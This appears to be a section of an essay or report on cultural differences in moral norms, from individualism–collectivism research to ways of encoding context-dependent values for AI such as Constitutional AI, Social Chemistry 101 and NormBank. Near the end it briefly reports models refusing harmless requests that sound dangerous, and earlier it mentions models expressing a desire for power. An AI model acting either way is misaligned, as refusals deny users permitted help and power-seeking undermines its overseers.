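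People who agree that they should help may also disagree about whether help is welcome. In *Will This Help Be Helpful?*, researchers asked 86 Americans and 96 Japanese people why they had not helped a stranger. The first reason Japanese participants gave was most often about what the stranger needed or wanted (36.5%, compared with 18.6% of Americans). Americans more often mentioned something about the stranger (20.9% against 6.3%) or about themselves (18.6% against 4.2%). An observer who saw only that nobody helped could mistake doubt about whether the stranger wanted help for indifference.

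### Comparing countries on questionnaires

Oyserman and her co-authors tested whether Americans are unusually individualist by combining 83 studies from 1980 to 1999. Fifty of the studies compared Americans and some Canadians with people in other countries, and the rest compared ethnic groups within the United States.

For each comparison they calculated an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals within the groups vary. They called values under 0.4 small and values above 0.7 large. In the table, a positive d means the American average was higher.

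| Country | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |
| Mainland China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| India | 0.29 | −0.56 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Germany | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The Chinese results, especially those from Taiwan and the mainland, fit the usual picture of an individualist West and a collectivist East, but the Japanese and Korean results do not. Koreans were no more collectivist than Americans, and Japanese respondents were very slightly less collectivist. India and Japan are only two points apart on Hofstede's scale, but Indians, unlike the Japanese, scored well above Americans on collectivism.

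The individualism and collectivism scales also worked as separate measures. If collectivism were the lack of individualism, the countries furthest below the United States on individualism would be the furthest above it on collectivism. The rank correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. People from many Latin American countries scored higher than Americans on both scales.

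The results for ethnic groups in the United States were also mixed. African Americans scored higher on individualism than European Americans (d = 0.31) and did not differ significantly from them on collectivism.

The measured differences depended heavily on what the questionnaires asked. Americans scored higher than the Japanese on individualism when the scale included questions about being unique (d = 0.49), but lower when it left them out (d = −0.66). Mainland Chinese respondents were far more collectivist than Americans on scales that asked about group harmony (d = −0.98), but only a little more so on scales that did not (d = −0.23). In *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, a comment on the meta-analysis, the anthropologist Alan Page Fiske (2002) concluded that such shifts cast doubt on the validity of the concepts themselves.

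Students also made up the samples in over 80% of the studies. Self-rating scales have a further problem, because people usually compare themselves with those around them. A Chinese student who is slightly more independent than her classmates may say she values independence "very much", the same answer a far more independent American might give. This would make real differences between countries look smaller, but it can't easily explain why the results for Taiwan and Japan differ so much, unless the effect is much stronger in Japan.

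In their review, Oyserman and colleagues found large cultural differences in how people explain behaviour, larger than those on most of the rating scales. Americans tended to attribute an action to the person's character, while East Asians gave more weight to the situation. The studies of this difference usually assumed that individualism caused it, without measuring individualism.

### Japan and the United States

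Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka disputed the idea that Japanese people are more collectivist than Americans. In *An Unsupported Common View* (1999), they reviewed 15 studies that compared the two countries, and 14 did not support the idea. The exception was Hofstede's, but Takano and Osaka argued that his individualism dimension had little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. They reached the same overall conclusion in a follow-up review in 2018.

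They also suggested that the idea became popular because Western observers, who already thought of themselves as individualists, saw Japanese people act collectively when their country was under severe international pressure. The observers attributed this behaviour to Japanese character, although people in most countries unite under threat.

The usual view could still be right if questionnaires hide a real difference because people compare themselves with their neighbours. Takano and Shunya Sogon tested this in 2008 by measuring behaviour. They used a well-known conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of a line after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer. Their participants were Japanese students from the same university clubs, where pressure to agree should have been strong. The students conformed no more often than Americans had in similar experiments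 among strangers.

Other behaviour does differ between the countries, but a difference in values may not be the reason. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which researchers offered participants a choice of four pens, three of one colour and one of another. Japanese participants were less likely than Americans to choose the odd one, unless the researchers told them that nobody would choose after them. Their caution seems to have come from a wish not to deprive the next person, which is a norm about a particular situation. Without the changed instructions, the researchers might have concluded that Japanese people dislike being different.

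### One dimension or several

If the scales disagree because each covers a different mix of topics, measuring the topics separately should help. Vivian Vignoles and a large international group did this in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy* (2016). They developed a questionnaire with 2,924 students in 16 countries, then tested it with 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. It covered how people see themselves in relation to others, which is close to Triandis's first criterion.

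The answers fell into seven dimensions. People differed in whether they

- saw themselves as different from others or similar to them,
- felt self-contained or connected to people close to them,
- made their own decisions or accepted guidance,
- relied on themselves or on others,
- behaved consistently or adapted to each situation,
- expressed their views or protected harmony,
- put their own interests or their commitments to others first.

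Cultural groups combined these dimensions in many ways, and a group could be independent on some and interdependent on others. This matters for the engineer who wants to correct her manager. People in a culture may freely express disagreement and still be expected to drop everything for a relative, so someone who knows they would help with a house move can infer little about how they would word the correction.

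A single scale may still work for some purposes. *Opposite Ends of the Same Stick?* tested whether individualism and collectivism are opposites, using individual answers from 50 studies and results from 149 publications. The conclusion depended on the questionnaire, the region and whether the researchers compared people or countries.

Thomas Talhelm, Liuqing Wei and colleagues argued for a narrower definition of collectivism in September 2026, in *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*. Many researchers expected people in collectivist cultures to agree more that "pleasure is spending time with others" and people in individualist cultures to agree more that "winning is everything". Survey answers tended to show the opposite for both statements. Agreement with statements about concrete duties in close relationships, such as helping a relative, distinguished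 collectivist cultures more reliably.

This definition makes it easier to reconcile Miller's results with the weak questionnaire results. Her studies asked about duties to particular people, whereas many collectivism scales mix such duties with enjoying company or seeking advice. In the meta-analysis, Americans' scores for belonging and seeking advice also did not follow the pattern for duty. Compared with people in Hong Kong, Americans scored higher on collectivism scales that included belonging (d = 0.41) and lower on those that left it out (d = −0.34).

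### How much a country's average says about a person

Even an accurately measured difference between countries does not show how much people within each country differ. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 558 studies that used Hofstede's dimensions, Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman found that about 80% of the variation in people's answers lay within countries rather than between them. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011) found in several large international surveys that countries accounted for only a small part of the variation in most personal values. Conformity came closest to being a value that people share within a country but that differs between countries.

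A worked example shows what such percentages mean for individuals. Suppose that two equally large countries differ on some value, that nationality explains 12% of the variance, and that answers within each country follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the two averages are d apart, each lies d/2 from the overall average, so the difference between countries adds (d/2)², or d²/4, to the variance. The share that nationality explains is

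(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d² / (d² + 4).

Setting this to 0.12 gives d² = 0.48 / 0.88 = 0.545, so d is about 0.74, a large difference by the usual standard in psychology.

If we pick one person at random from each country, the gap between their scores averages 0.74, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, because both people's scores vary. Dividing 0.74 by 1.41 gives 0.52. About 70% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.52 standard deviations below its mean, so the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 23% of people in the higher-scoring country score below the other country's average.

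The same calculation can be applied to the effect sizes from the meta-analysis.

| Difference from the United States | d | Variance explained | Chance that a random person fits the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, higher collectivism | 1.06 | 22% | 77% |
| Mainland China, higher collectivism | 0.66 | 10% | 68% |
| India, higher collectivism | 0.56 | 7% | 65% |
| Japan, lower individualism | 0.25 | 2% | 57% |

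The 20% figure from Taras and his co-authors does not translate as directly, because it covers many countries, and some pairs of countries are much further apart than others.

Nationality may matter somewhat more than these figures imply, for two reasons. First, people misread survey questions or answer carelessly, and the resulting noise counts as variation within countries. If noise made up 30% of the variance within each country in the worked example, removing it would raise d from 0.74 to 0.88 and the 70% figure to 73%. Second, and more importantly, most of these surveys ask about personal values. People may differ widely in what they care about and still agree on what their community expects (the landlords who privately accepted unmarried couples are an example of the reverse). Nationality could then predict a norm better than it predicts the values of the people who follow it.

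Part of the variation within countries follows religion and social class. For *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen interviewed 80 adults aged 35 to 55 in India and the United States who were likely to be either religiously orthodox or progressive. In both countries, progressive participants reasoned more in terms of individual rights and harm, and orthodox participants more in terms of a sacred order. *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development* describes a study by Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) in Brazil and the United States, in which people of high social status tended to judge by individual harm and rights.

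### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates (a correlation of −0.53), but foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (0.12). The state figures were misleading because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

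Hofstede warned that his country scores could not explain individual behaviour. According to Oyserman and colleagues, many researchers have used them that way anyway, attributing any difference between participants from two countries to individualism because the countries differ on his index. This assumes that the scores apply outside the workplace, have stayed the same since the 1970s and describe individuals. Japanese workers moved towards individualism between Hofstede's two rounds of surveys, which casts doubt on the scores' stability.

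Ren and colleagues suspected that scientists in collectivist cultures more often list colleagues who did little of the work as co-authors, to avoid offending them or to repay a favour. They first counted how many authors were listed on papers from 21 countries in three leading journals. Countries with higher individualism scores tended to have fewer authors per paper (correlation −0.53). But Indian papers had the fewest, averaging 2.5 authors compared with 4.9 for American papers and 10.0 for Japanese ones, even though India and Japan have similar individualism scores.

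A long list of authors may also reflect a large team, so the researchers then asked scientists about their own conduct. Those in collectivist countries reported more undeserved authorship, but the gap was 0.23 of a point on a four-point scale. The analysis included only 23 scientists from collectivist countries, and just 2.8% of the scientists contacted had completed the survey. A later study of Chinese scientists found the same link between collectivism and undeserved authorship among individuals. This within-country result supports a claim about individuals, which the correlation across countries could not support alone.

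The link between people's outlook and their conduct can also vary between societies. *Interactive effects of levels of individualism–collectivism on cooperation* combined 201 studies of cooperation at work and measured individualism and collectivism separately for individuals, organisations and societies. In collectivist societies, individuals' orientation was more closely related to how well they cooperated than it was in individualist societies. An assistant that knew how a user felt about her team would therefore still need to know something about the people she works with to predict how well she would cooperate.

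## Do different norms rest on different values?

British drivers keep to the left and French drivers to the right, but both do so to avoid collisions. A driver who moves between the two countries changes sides without changing her values. Other differences, such as the one Miller found between Indians and Americans over declining a friend's minor request, may reflect different values.

A disagreement about norms is situational if it would disappear among people with the same circumstances and factual beliefs, and fundamental if it would remain. If all such disagreements were situational, an AI system could work out every local norm from one set of values and a good description of each context. If some are fundamental, the system also needs to know which values each community puts first.

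A worked example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that the engineer who found errors in her manager's figures could work at any of four firms. In each, people decide whether to copy the team in by comparing how much the team gains from hearing at once with how much a public correction embarrasses the manager:

score = gain − w × embarrassment

Here w is the weight people give to his embarrassment. If the score is above zero, the firm's norm is to copy in the team.

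| Firm | Gain | Embarrassment | w | Score | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Copy the team in |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | Write privately |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Copy the team in |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | Write privately |

Firms A and B have different norms only because their situations differ. In A the team needs the figures today and public corrections are routine, while in B nobody needs them for a month and a public correction suggests incompetence. A system that gave the manager's embarrassment a weight of 1 everywhere would get both norms right if it had these facts. It would get D wrong, because the facts there are the same as in C but people care twice as much about the manager's embarrassment. Developers could add the label "firm D", but the label would only be another way of storing D's weight.

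The reason for a norm also matters when circumstances change. People in B and D currently favour a private message. If the gain to the team rose to 3.5 in both firms, people in B would start copying the team in (3.5 − 3 = 0.5), but people in D would not (3.5 − 4 = −0.5). The example assumes that people weigh values in a regular way. Moral particularists, philosophers who doubt that morality follows general principles, would dispute this.

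### Burial customs in Herodotus

In the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Herodotus told a story about conflicting norms. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks at his court what payment would persuade them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers, and they said that nothing would. He then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what they would take to burn the bodies, as the Greeks did. They cried out and told him not to speak of such a thing. Herodotus concluded that the poet Pindar was right to call custom the king of all.

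In Herodotus's story, both the Greeks and the Callatiae were horrified at the idea of dishonouring their fathers. This suggests that they shared a value and disagreed about how to honour the dead, though readers often take the story as evidence that different peoples have different values. Herodotus does not report what either group believed happened to the dead. Suppose the Callatiae thought that eating a father's body kept him present in his children. If a Greek who came to believe this would gladly do the same, the disagreement was situational. If he would still think it wrong, it may have been fundamental.

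Even if cultures shared the value "honour your dead parents", an AI system could not work out from that value alone how to advise a grieving family. The value does not imply either cremating the dead or eating them, so the system would also need to know the beliefs and customs that make one of these practices respectful.

### What an act means to the people who do it

The psychologist Karl Duncker generalized this kind of explanation in *Ethical Relativity?* (1939). He held that people judge an act by its meaning in the situation, so two societies disagree about values only if they judge the same meaning differently. For example, medieval Christians condemned lending money at interest, and later Europeans accepted it. A medieval borrower was typically someone in need, and charging him interest exploited his distress. A later borrower was often a merchant who used the loan to make a profit,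 and the lender asked for a share of it. People could therefore come to accept interest and still condemn exploiting the needy.

Solomon Asch argued in *Social Psychology* (1952) that different norms can rest on the same values. He considered societies in which children kill their parents before the parents grow frail with age. If people there believe that the dead keep the bodily condition they died in, the killing spares a parent an afterlife of weakness. An outsider who calls it murder may care about his own parents just as much.

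Circumstances, like beliefs, can make norms differ even when values are the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), someone who judges customs in two societies by their consequences thinks polygamy is right in one, where its effects are good, and wrong in the other, where they are bad.

Duncker and Asch's argument depends on what counts as the meaning of an act. If the meaning includes only beliefs that people could give up without changing their values, such as beliefs about the afterlife, researchers can check whether those beliefs differ. If it also includes how cruel or disrespectful the act seems, every difference in values becomes a difference in meaning, and no evidence could count against the argument.

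Such explanations probably don't cover every case. In *Descriptive relativism* (1998), the philosopher David Wong gives a relativist's reply that they cannot account for disagreements about eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. The dispute about the foetus may come partly from different beliefs about the soul, which would make it situational. The last case is harder to explain this way, because people can agree on exactly who would die and still disagree about what to do.

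### Brandt's Hopi fieldwork

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a disagreement that differences in belief could not explain. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he interviewed Hopi people in Arizona about right and wrong. He learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. An informant told him that nobody objected.

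Brandt considered whether the Hopi understood the act differently from people who would call it cruel. They might have thought that birds felt no pain, or that animals were rewarded after death for their suffering. He found no such beliefs and concluded that the difference was probably one of basic attitude.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that it is very hard to establish a fundamental disagreement in this way. The observer has to know that both sides understand the act in the same way, which requires a full grasp of another community's beliefs. Brandt could rule out only the explanations that occurred to him. He also relied on informants, and members of a community often disagree about its customs. An informant who says that nobody objects may not know about the people who do, or may prefer not to mention them.

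But agreement is hard to establish for the same reasons. Anyone who claims that the Greeks and the Callatiae both valued honouring their parents also needs to know how each group understood honour, and Herodotus's few lines don't explain this. So Moody-Adams's objection gives developers no reason to assume that one set of values underlies all norms.

Donald Davidson had a more general reason for doubting that moral disagreement can be extensive. He argued that if a translator concluded that another people had mostly false beliefs about trees, the translator had more likely mistranslated their word for "tree". He thought the same was true of moral words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that moral words may be more like "amusing", since people can find very different things funny without any mistranslation. Davidson's argument would still allow for an isolated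 disagreement such as the one about birds.

### Choosing a pen

Brandt could only ask people about their beliefs, but experimenters can also change the situation and see whether a difference between two groups remains. Researchers have done this with the choice of an odd-coloured pen, discussed in the previous section.

The psychologists Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus (1999) ran the original experiment, in which they offered people a pen for completing a survey. When four of the five pens were the same colour, 77% of European Americans and 31% of East Asians took the odd one, according to Hasegawa's (長谷川) Japanese discussion of the research, *「文化」をめぐる行動随伴性 (1)*. Kim and Markus explained the gap by learned preferences, for being unique among Americans and for conforming among East Asians.

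Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008), in *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, suspected that the East Asian participants were avoiding the odd pen so as not to offend others who might want it. They asked 55 students in Japan and 50 in the United States which pen they would take in several imagined situations. When the students were given no further details, 53% of the Japanese and 70% of the Americans said they would take the odd one. When they imagined choosing last, the figures were 71% and 72%. When they imagined choosing first of five people, the American figure fell to about the Japanese level.

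According to Yamagishi and his co-authors, the two groups had similar preferences and agreed about when taking the odd pen would be inconsiderate. But when the situation was unclear, the Japanese chose as if others were waiting, and the Americans as if nobody was. The researchers call this a default strategy. They argue that where people who lose their place in a group can't easily join another, it is safer to be too careful about giving offence than not careful enough. Such caution can persist even if few people value conformity. The researchers cite a survey in which most Japanese respondents said they held individualist values themselves but believed other Japanese people held collectivist ones.

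In a second study, 654 Japanese students chose real pens. Fewer took the odd one when the experimenter held out the cup than when they chose alone in a booth. The only Americans in this study were 30 students who chose in front of the experimenter. Of these, 63% took the odd pen, compared with 35% of Japanese students in the same situation. The finding that Japanese and American choices converge once the situation is clear therefore comes from what about a hundred students imagined they would do.

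If this holds, a system that paired the label "Japan" with the norm "choose what most people choose" would give bad advice to someone who was last in line. A description of the situation would work better than the label. But people often leave such details out, as the engineer did when she asked for help with her message, and the system then needs information about what people in her community would assume. Choosing a free pen is also a minor decision, and different assumptions about it don't show that different assumptions also explain why Indians and Americans disagree about helping a friend.

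### Cooperative morals in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared values in anthropologists' descriptions of societies, which cover a much wider range of conduct. They theorised that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

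They used a sample of 60 societies, designed by anthropologists to represent the world's cultures, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and related subjects from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). For dividing disputed resources, kappa was only 0.14, mainly because the third coder had included sharing of every kind. The coders settled their differences by discussion.

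Of the 962 moral judgements in the paragraphs, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, an island society in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

This is strong evidence that none of these societies regards any of the seven behaviours as generally bad. It is weaker evidence that they all value all seven, because the records for an average society covered only 4.4 of them. The gaps may reflect what ethnographers chose to write about.

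Societies can also agree at this level and still have very different norms. The coders counted "using appropriate forms of address" as respect for superiors and "adopting local conventions" as helping one's group. They would therefore count both a society that requires titles and one that forbids them as approving of appropriate forms of address.

Many hard cases also involve a conflict between approved behaviours, such as the engineer's duties to respect her manager and help her team. Curry and colleagues noted 18 other cases in the records where such duties conflicted, half of them involving a choice between helping family and helping one's group, but they did not compare how societies resolve these conflicts. In Miller and Bersoff's train-ticket dilemma, Indians and Americans could approve of both helping friends and respecting property and still rank the two differently.

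### Everyday norms in 90 societies

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) measured such priorities by surveying 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. They based their main results on the 17,288 people in 71 societies whose answers arrived by a deadline set in advance. Participants used a six-point scale to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and eating, would be in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus. Some also chose what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved, from a short list that included "vulgar", "inconsiderate" and "lacks sense".

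The researchers also gave participants nine dilemmas about protecting individuals and upholding group loyalty, authority or purity, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin. They scored each society on the answers, from −1.9 for Ethiopia to 1.3 for Sweden. Higher scores meant that participants gave more priority to protecting individuals.

They found that people in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the societies objected to the same behaviours for the same reasons. Across the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. People in both halves generally agreed, for example, that kissing in a job interview is vulgar and that laughing aloud in a library is inconsiderate. Duncker's explanation doesn't seem to apply to these behaviours, because they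 had much the same meaning in both halves.

Like firms C and D, the societies differed in how much weight they gave each objection. Those that gave priority to individuals were more permissive overall and more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Ratings were 0.28 of a step more permissive for each additional point on a society's score. Ethiopia and Sweden are 3.2 points apart, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 of a step on the six-point scale.

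Norms varied far more between situations than between societies. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who asked whether an ordinary behaviour was acceptable would probably get a similar answer abroad and at home. An AI system that knew the situation would therefore judge most of these behaviours about right, and weights for each community would improve its answers.

It is less clear whether the difference in weights is fundamental. Wealth does not fully explain it, since the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for income per head. But societies with lower scores also had much stronger belief in God (a correlation of −0.83). If people care more about purity because they think God requires it, their disagreement with others rests partly on a religious belief, and Asch could call it situational. Researchers would have to find out whether people who lost that belief would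 also stop objecting to vulgar behaviour.

The study has other limits. Participants chose their objections from a list that the researchers wrote, which may have made societies look more alike. Their average age was 27, and at least half were students. Eriksson and colleagues say they did not study hierarchical settings, where concerns about authority would matter. The engineer's problem arises in such a setting, so the small differences between societies on eating or singing in public may not extend to correcting a manager.

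### Relativism and universalism

Philosophers use "relativism" for several claims about moral differences. One of them, descriptive relativism, is about what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that deep and widespread moral disagreements exist between societies and matter much more than the agreements. To support this view, a descriptive relativist needs evidence of many fundamental disagreements like the one Brandt thought he had found, not just situational ones.

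Universalism, the opposing claim about beliefs, holds that all societies share some moral values. The seven cooperative behaviours are candidates for such values, and a society that condemned helping relatives would be a counterexample. The findings about cooperation and everyday behaviour make the strongest forms of descriptive relativism unlikely, but they are compatible with a moderate form, in which societies share most values and rank them differently.

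Universalists may also claim that some moral judgements are true for everyone, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls moral objectivism. Surveys cannot settle this, because everyone might agree and be wrong, and some people might be right even when others disagree. Objectivists therefore look for mistakes behind disagreements, such as false beliefs, bad reasoning or prejudice, and expect well-informed, reasonable people to have grounds for resolving most disagreements.

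Metaethical relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. It doesn't follow from descriptive relativism, because one side in a fundamental disagreement could still be wrong. Metaethical relativists rely on disagreements in which neither side has made a mistake about facts or logic. Objectivists reply that nobody can be sure such a mistake won't turn up. Even if no mistake exists, a sceptic can conclude that nobody knows the moral truth, without accepting that each group has its own.

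Wong defends an intermediate position he calls pluralistic relativism. He thinks more than one morality can be true but human nature limits which ones can be. In his view, morality has to help people cooperate and flourish, so a code that makes cooperation impossible is not a true morality even if a whole society accepts it. True moralities can share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently. Wong distinguishes moralities centred on relationships from moralities centred on rights, a contrast similar to the one Miller found between India and the United States.

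Evidence that people can cooperate and flourish under several rankings of the same values would support Wong's view, and evidence that they can do so under only one would count against it. He also appeals to what he calls moral ambivalence, in which someone disagrees with another person's judgement but recognises it as reasonable and becomes less sure that their own is the only right one. If firms C and D both worked well, Wong could accept the weight each gives to the manager's embarrassment, while an objectivist might still ask which firm was giving it too much or too little.

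None of these positions settles how to treat people with different norms. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) defines normative relativism as the further claim that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. This claim bears on whose norms an AI system ought to follow.

Metaethical relativists also have to say which group sets the standard. People belong to several groups at once, and someone's religion and nation may have opposite views on abortion. Developers who attach norms to communities face the same problem in practice. The engineer may belong to a profession that expects her to report errors openly, a firm that expects her to protect her manager's reputation, and a family that taught her never to correct her elders in public.

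## How are context-dependent values written down for AI systems?

Developers who want a model to follow different norms in different contexts need to write down the norms, the contexts, and which norms apply in which contexts. Existing methods differ mainly in how much of the context they record. Some developers write a list of general principles and rely on the model to apply them to each case. Some researchers instead collect judgments about thousands of specific situations.

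### General principles

Constitutional AI is the best-known scheme that relies on general principles. Anthropic, which developed it, trains a model in two stages, according to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). In the first, supervised stage, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model uses the same principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices replace human labels in reinforcement learning.

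One motive for writing the principles down was openness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced the method, argues that nobody can build a general assistant without choosing some principles for it, even if they remain hidden. A written list lets people read the principles, and developers can revise it without collecting new human labels.

The list of principles given to a model can be very short. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn ethical behaviour from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They concluded that general and specific principles were both useful. They focused on conduct such as a model expressing a desire for power, about which cultures probably disagree less than they do about manners.

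General principles leave the model to work out how they apply in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a conversation about a child who refuses his prescribed medication. They had Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. When the parent said they felt overwhelmed, the model chose a principle favouring the answer most supportive of "life, liberty, and personal security". Almost any sympathetic reply would satisfy that principle.

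In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of guidelines with an 84-page document that gives the reasons for its values as well as stating them (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). The company's models had trouble applying the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts giving a model clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good values in it. The company moved towards cultivating values but kept some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). Anthropic may also add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Outside those subjects, the model has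 to work out most of the context using its own judgment.

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that it could work to have a model rate its own answers by a word such as "wise" or "context appropriate". A model that has learned from a vast amount of writing about offices may know quite well when bluntness gives offence. But they object that nobody could then find out which values the model was using. They also see no way to ensure that these would be the best values rather than average ones, or ones its training data happened to favour. The second problem is especially serious for a model that serves many cultures, because it could apply one community's idea of an appropriate message to everyone.

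### Rules of thumb

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) began with situations instead of principles. They gathered 104,000 one-sentence descriptions of situations from the American advice column Dear Abby, a collection of short everyday stories, and two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid workers then wrote between one and five "rules of thumb" for each situation, 292,000 in all. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, and to make sense without the original situation, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

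In one entry, someone wants to withdraw a friend's wedding invitation because the friend has been disparaging the marriage. One rule is that withdrawing an invitation is reasonable if the person is no longer a friend. Another is that telling someone they can't come after inviting them is "tacky". The collection includes both rules without ranking them.

Workers also filled in 12 fields for each rule. Some record which person in the situation should follow the rule, whether it concerns morality, social convention or advice, and what share of people would probably agree with it. Another classifies the rule by moral foundation, a grouping from psychology that covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Others record how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel for or against it. The researchers' example for authority resembles the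 engineer's problem: "It's rude to walk away from your boss while they are talking to you."

The judgments reflect American norms. Of the 137 workers, 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more and 89% identified as white, and the researchers limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America. The questions cover what is legal where the worker lives and what pressure the worker and people they know feel. But the entry doesn't record which community the judgments come from, so a developer who trained a model on the rule about bosses would teach it an American norm as if it held everywhere.

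When 50 of these workers rated each of 400 rules, women and city dwellers expected slightly more people to agree with the judgments than men and rural workers did.

The researchers then trained language models of the time to write rules for situations they had not seen. People rated the relevance of the best model's rules at 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The models were much less reliable when asked to write a rule with specified properties. The best score for matching a requested level of cultural pressure was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. A model could therefore write a relevant rule about bosses but misjudge how strongly people feel about it.

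### Norms with conditions

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built *NormBank*, a collection of 155,000 norms that states the conditions for each one. The conditions matter because one more fact can reverse a judgment. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and fine to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. They call such norms non-monotonic.

A NormBank entry consists of a setting, such as a restaurant; a behaviour; a label ("expected", "okay" or "unexpected"); and the conditions under which the label holds. Conditions can concern a person's role, their attributes (such as age or religion), what else they are doing, or the environment, including the time, noise level and country. Entries have 2.6 conditions on average. In one entry, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay when the smoker is an adult, the other passenger is neither a young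 child nor bothered by smoke, and the limousine's rules allow it. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to list roles and behaviours for 129 settings. Annotators then described circumstances in which each label would apply to a given behaviour and setting.

In this format, an invented entry for the engineer's case might give the setting as an office and the behaviour as "correct a colleague's figures in an email to the team".

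| Label | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Expected | The sender's role is "appointed checker" |
| Okay | The sender's role is "junior engineer" AND the colleague's role is "senior manager" AND the country is not A |
| Unexpected | The sender's role is "junior engineer" AND the colleague's role is "senior manager" AND the country is A |

This is more useful than a bare rule because it shows that the norm depends on rank and place. But "okay" does not help a system choose between "The load figures are wrong" and "I may be misreading the table". Annotators would need to list each degree of directness as a separate behaviour. The entry also leaves out the reason for the norm. In the earlier example of four firms, people in firms B and D both wrote privately, but only those in B would act differently if the team needed the figures urgently. Their entries would be identical until an annotator thought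 to add urgency as a condition.

NormBank uses country as a stand-in for regional culture, an idea that Ziems and colleagues take from Meyer's *The Culture Map*. However, all the annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, so an entry about Cambodia records what someone in the United States believes about Cambodia. One annotator, who apparently knew the Cambodian tradition of Pithi Srang Preah, marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while another, unfamiliar with it, marked it as unexpected. When other people checked a sample of the human-written entries, a majority judged only 55% of them fully correct. The researchers attribute such disagreements to differences in age, profession and worldview.

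No collection can cover every combination of conditions, so Ziems and colleagues tested whether models could fill the gaps. The best of three small models predicted the right label 75% of the time for pairs of setting and behaviour that were absent from its training data. The researchers acknowledge that some situations are too complicated to express as a list of conditions. They stress that NormBank describes what people expect, not what anyone ought to do. Its users must agree not to use it for advice, which would include helping the engineer with her message.

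### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues designed the moral graph to guide a model's behavior, so it records both the values people hold and which ones they consider better in a given context. They wanted it to be fine-grained because many values are specific to a role, such as a doctor's, and people in all these roles now ask AI assistants for help. They blame vague principles when models promote diversity where it is out of place or refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

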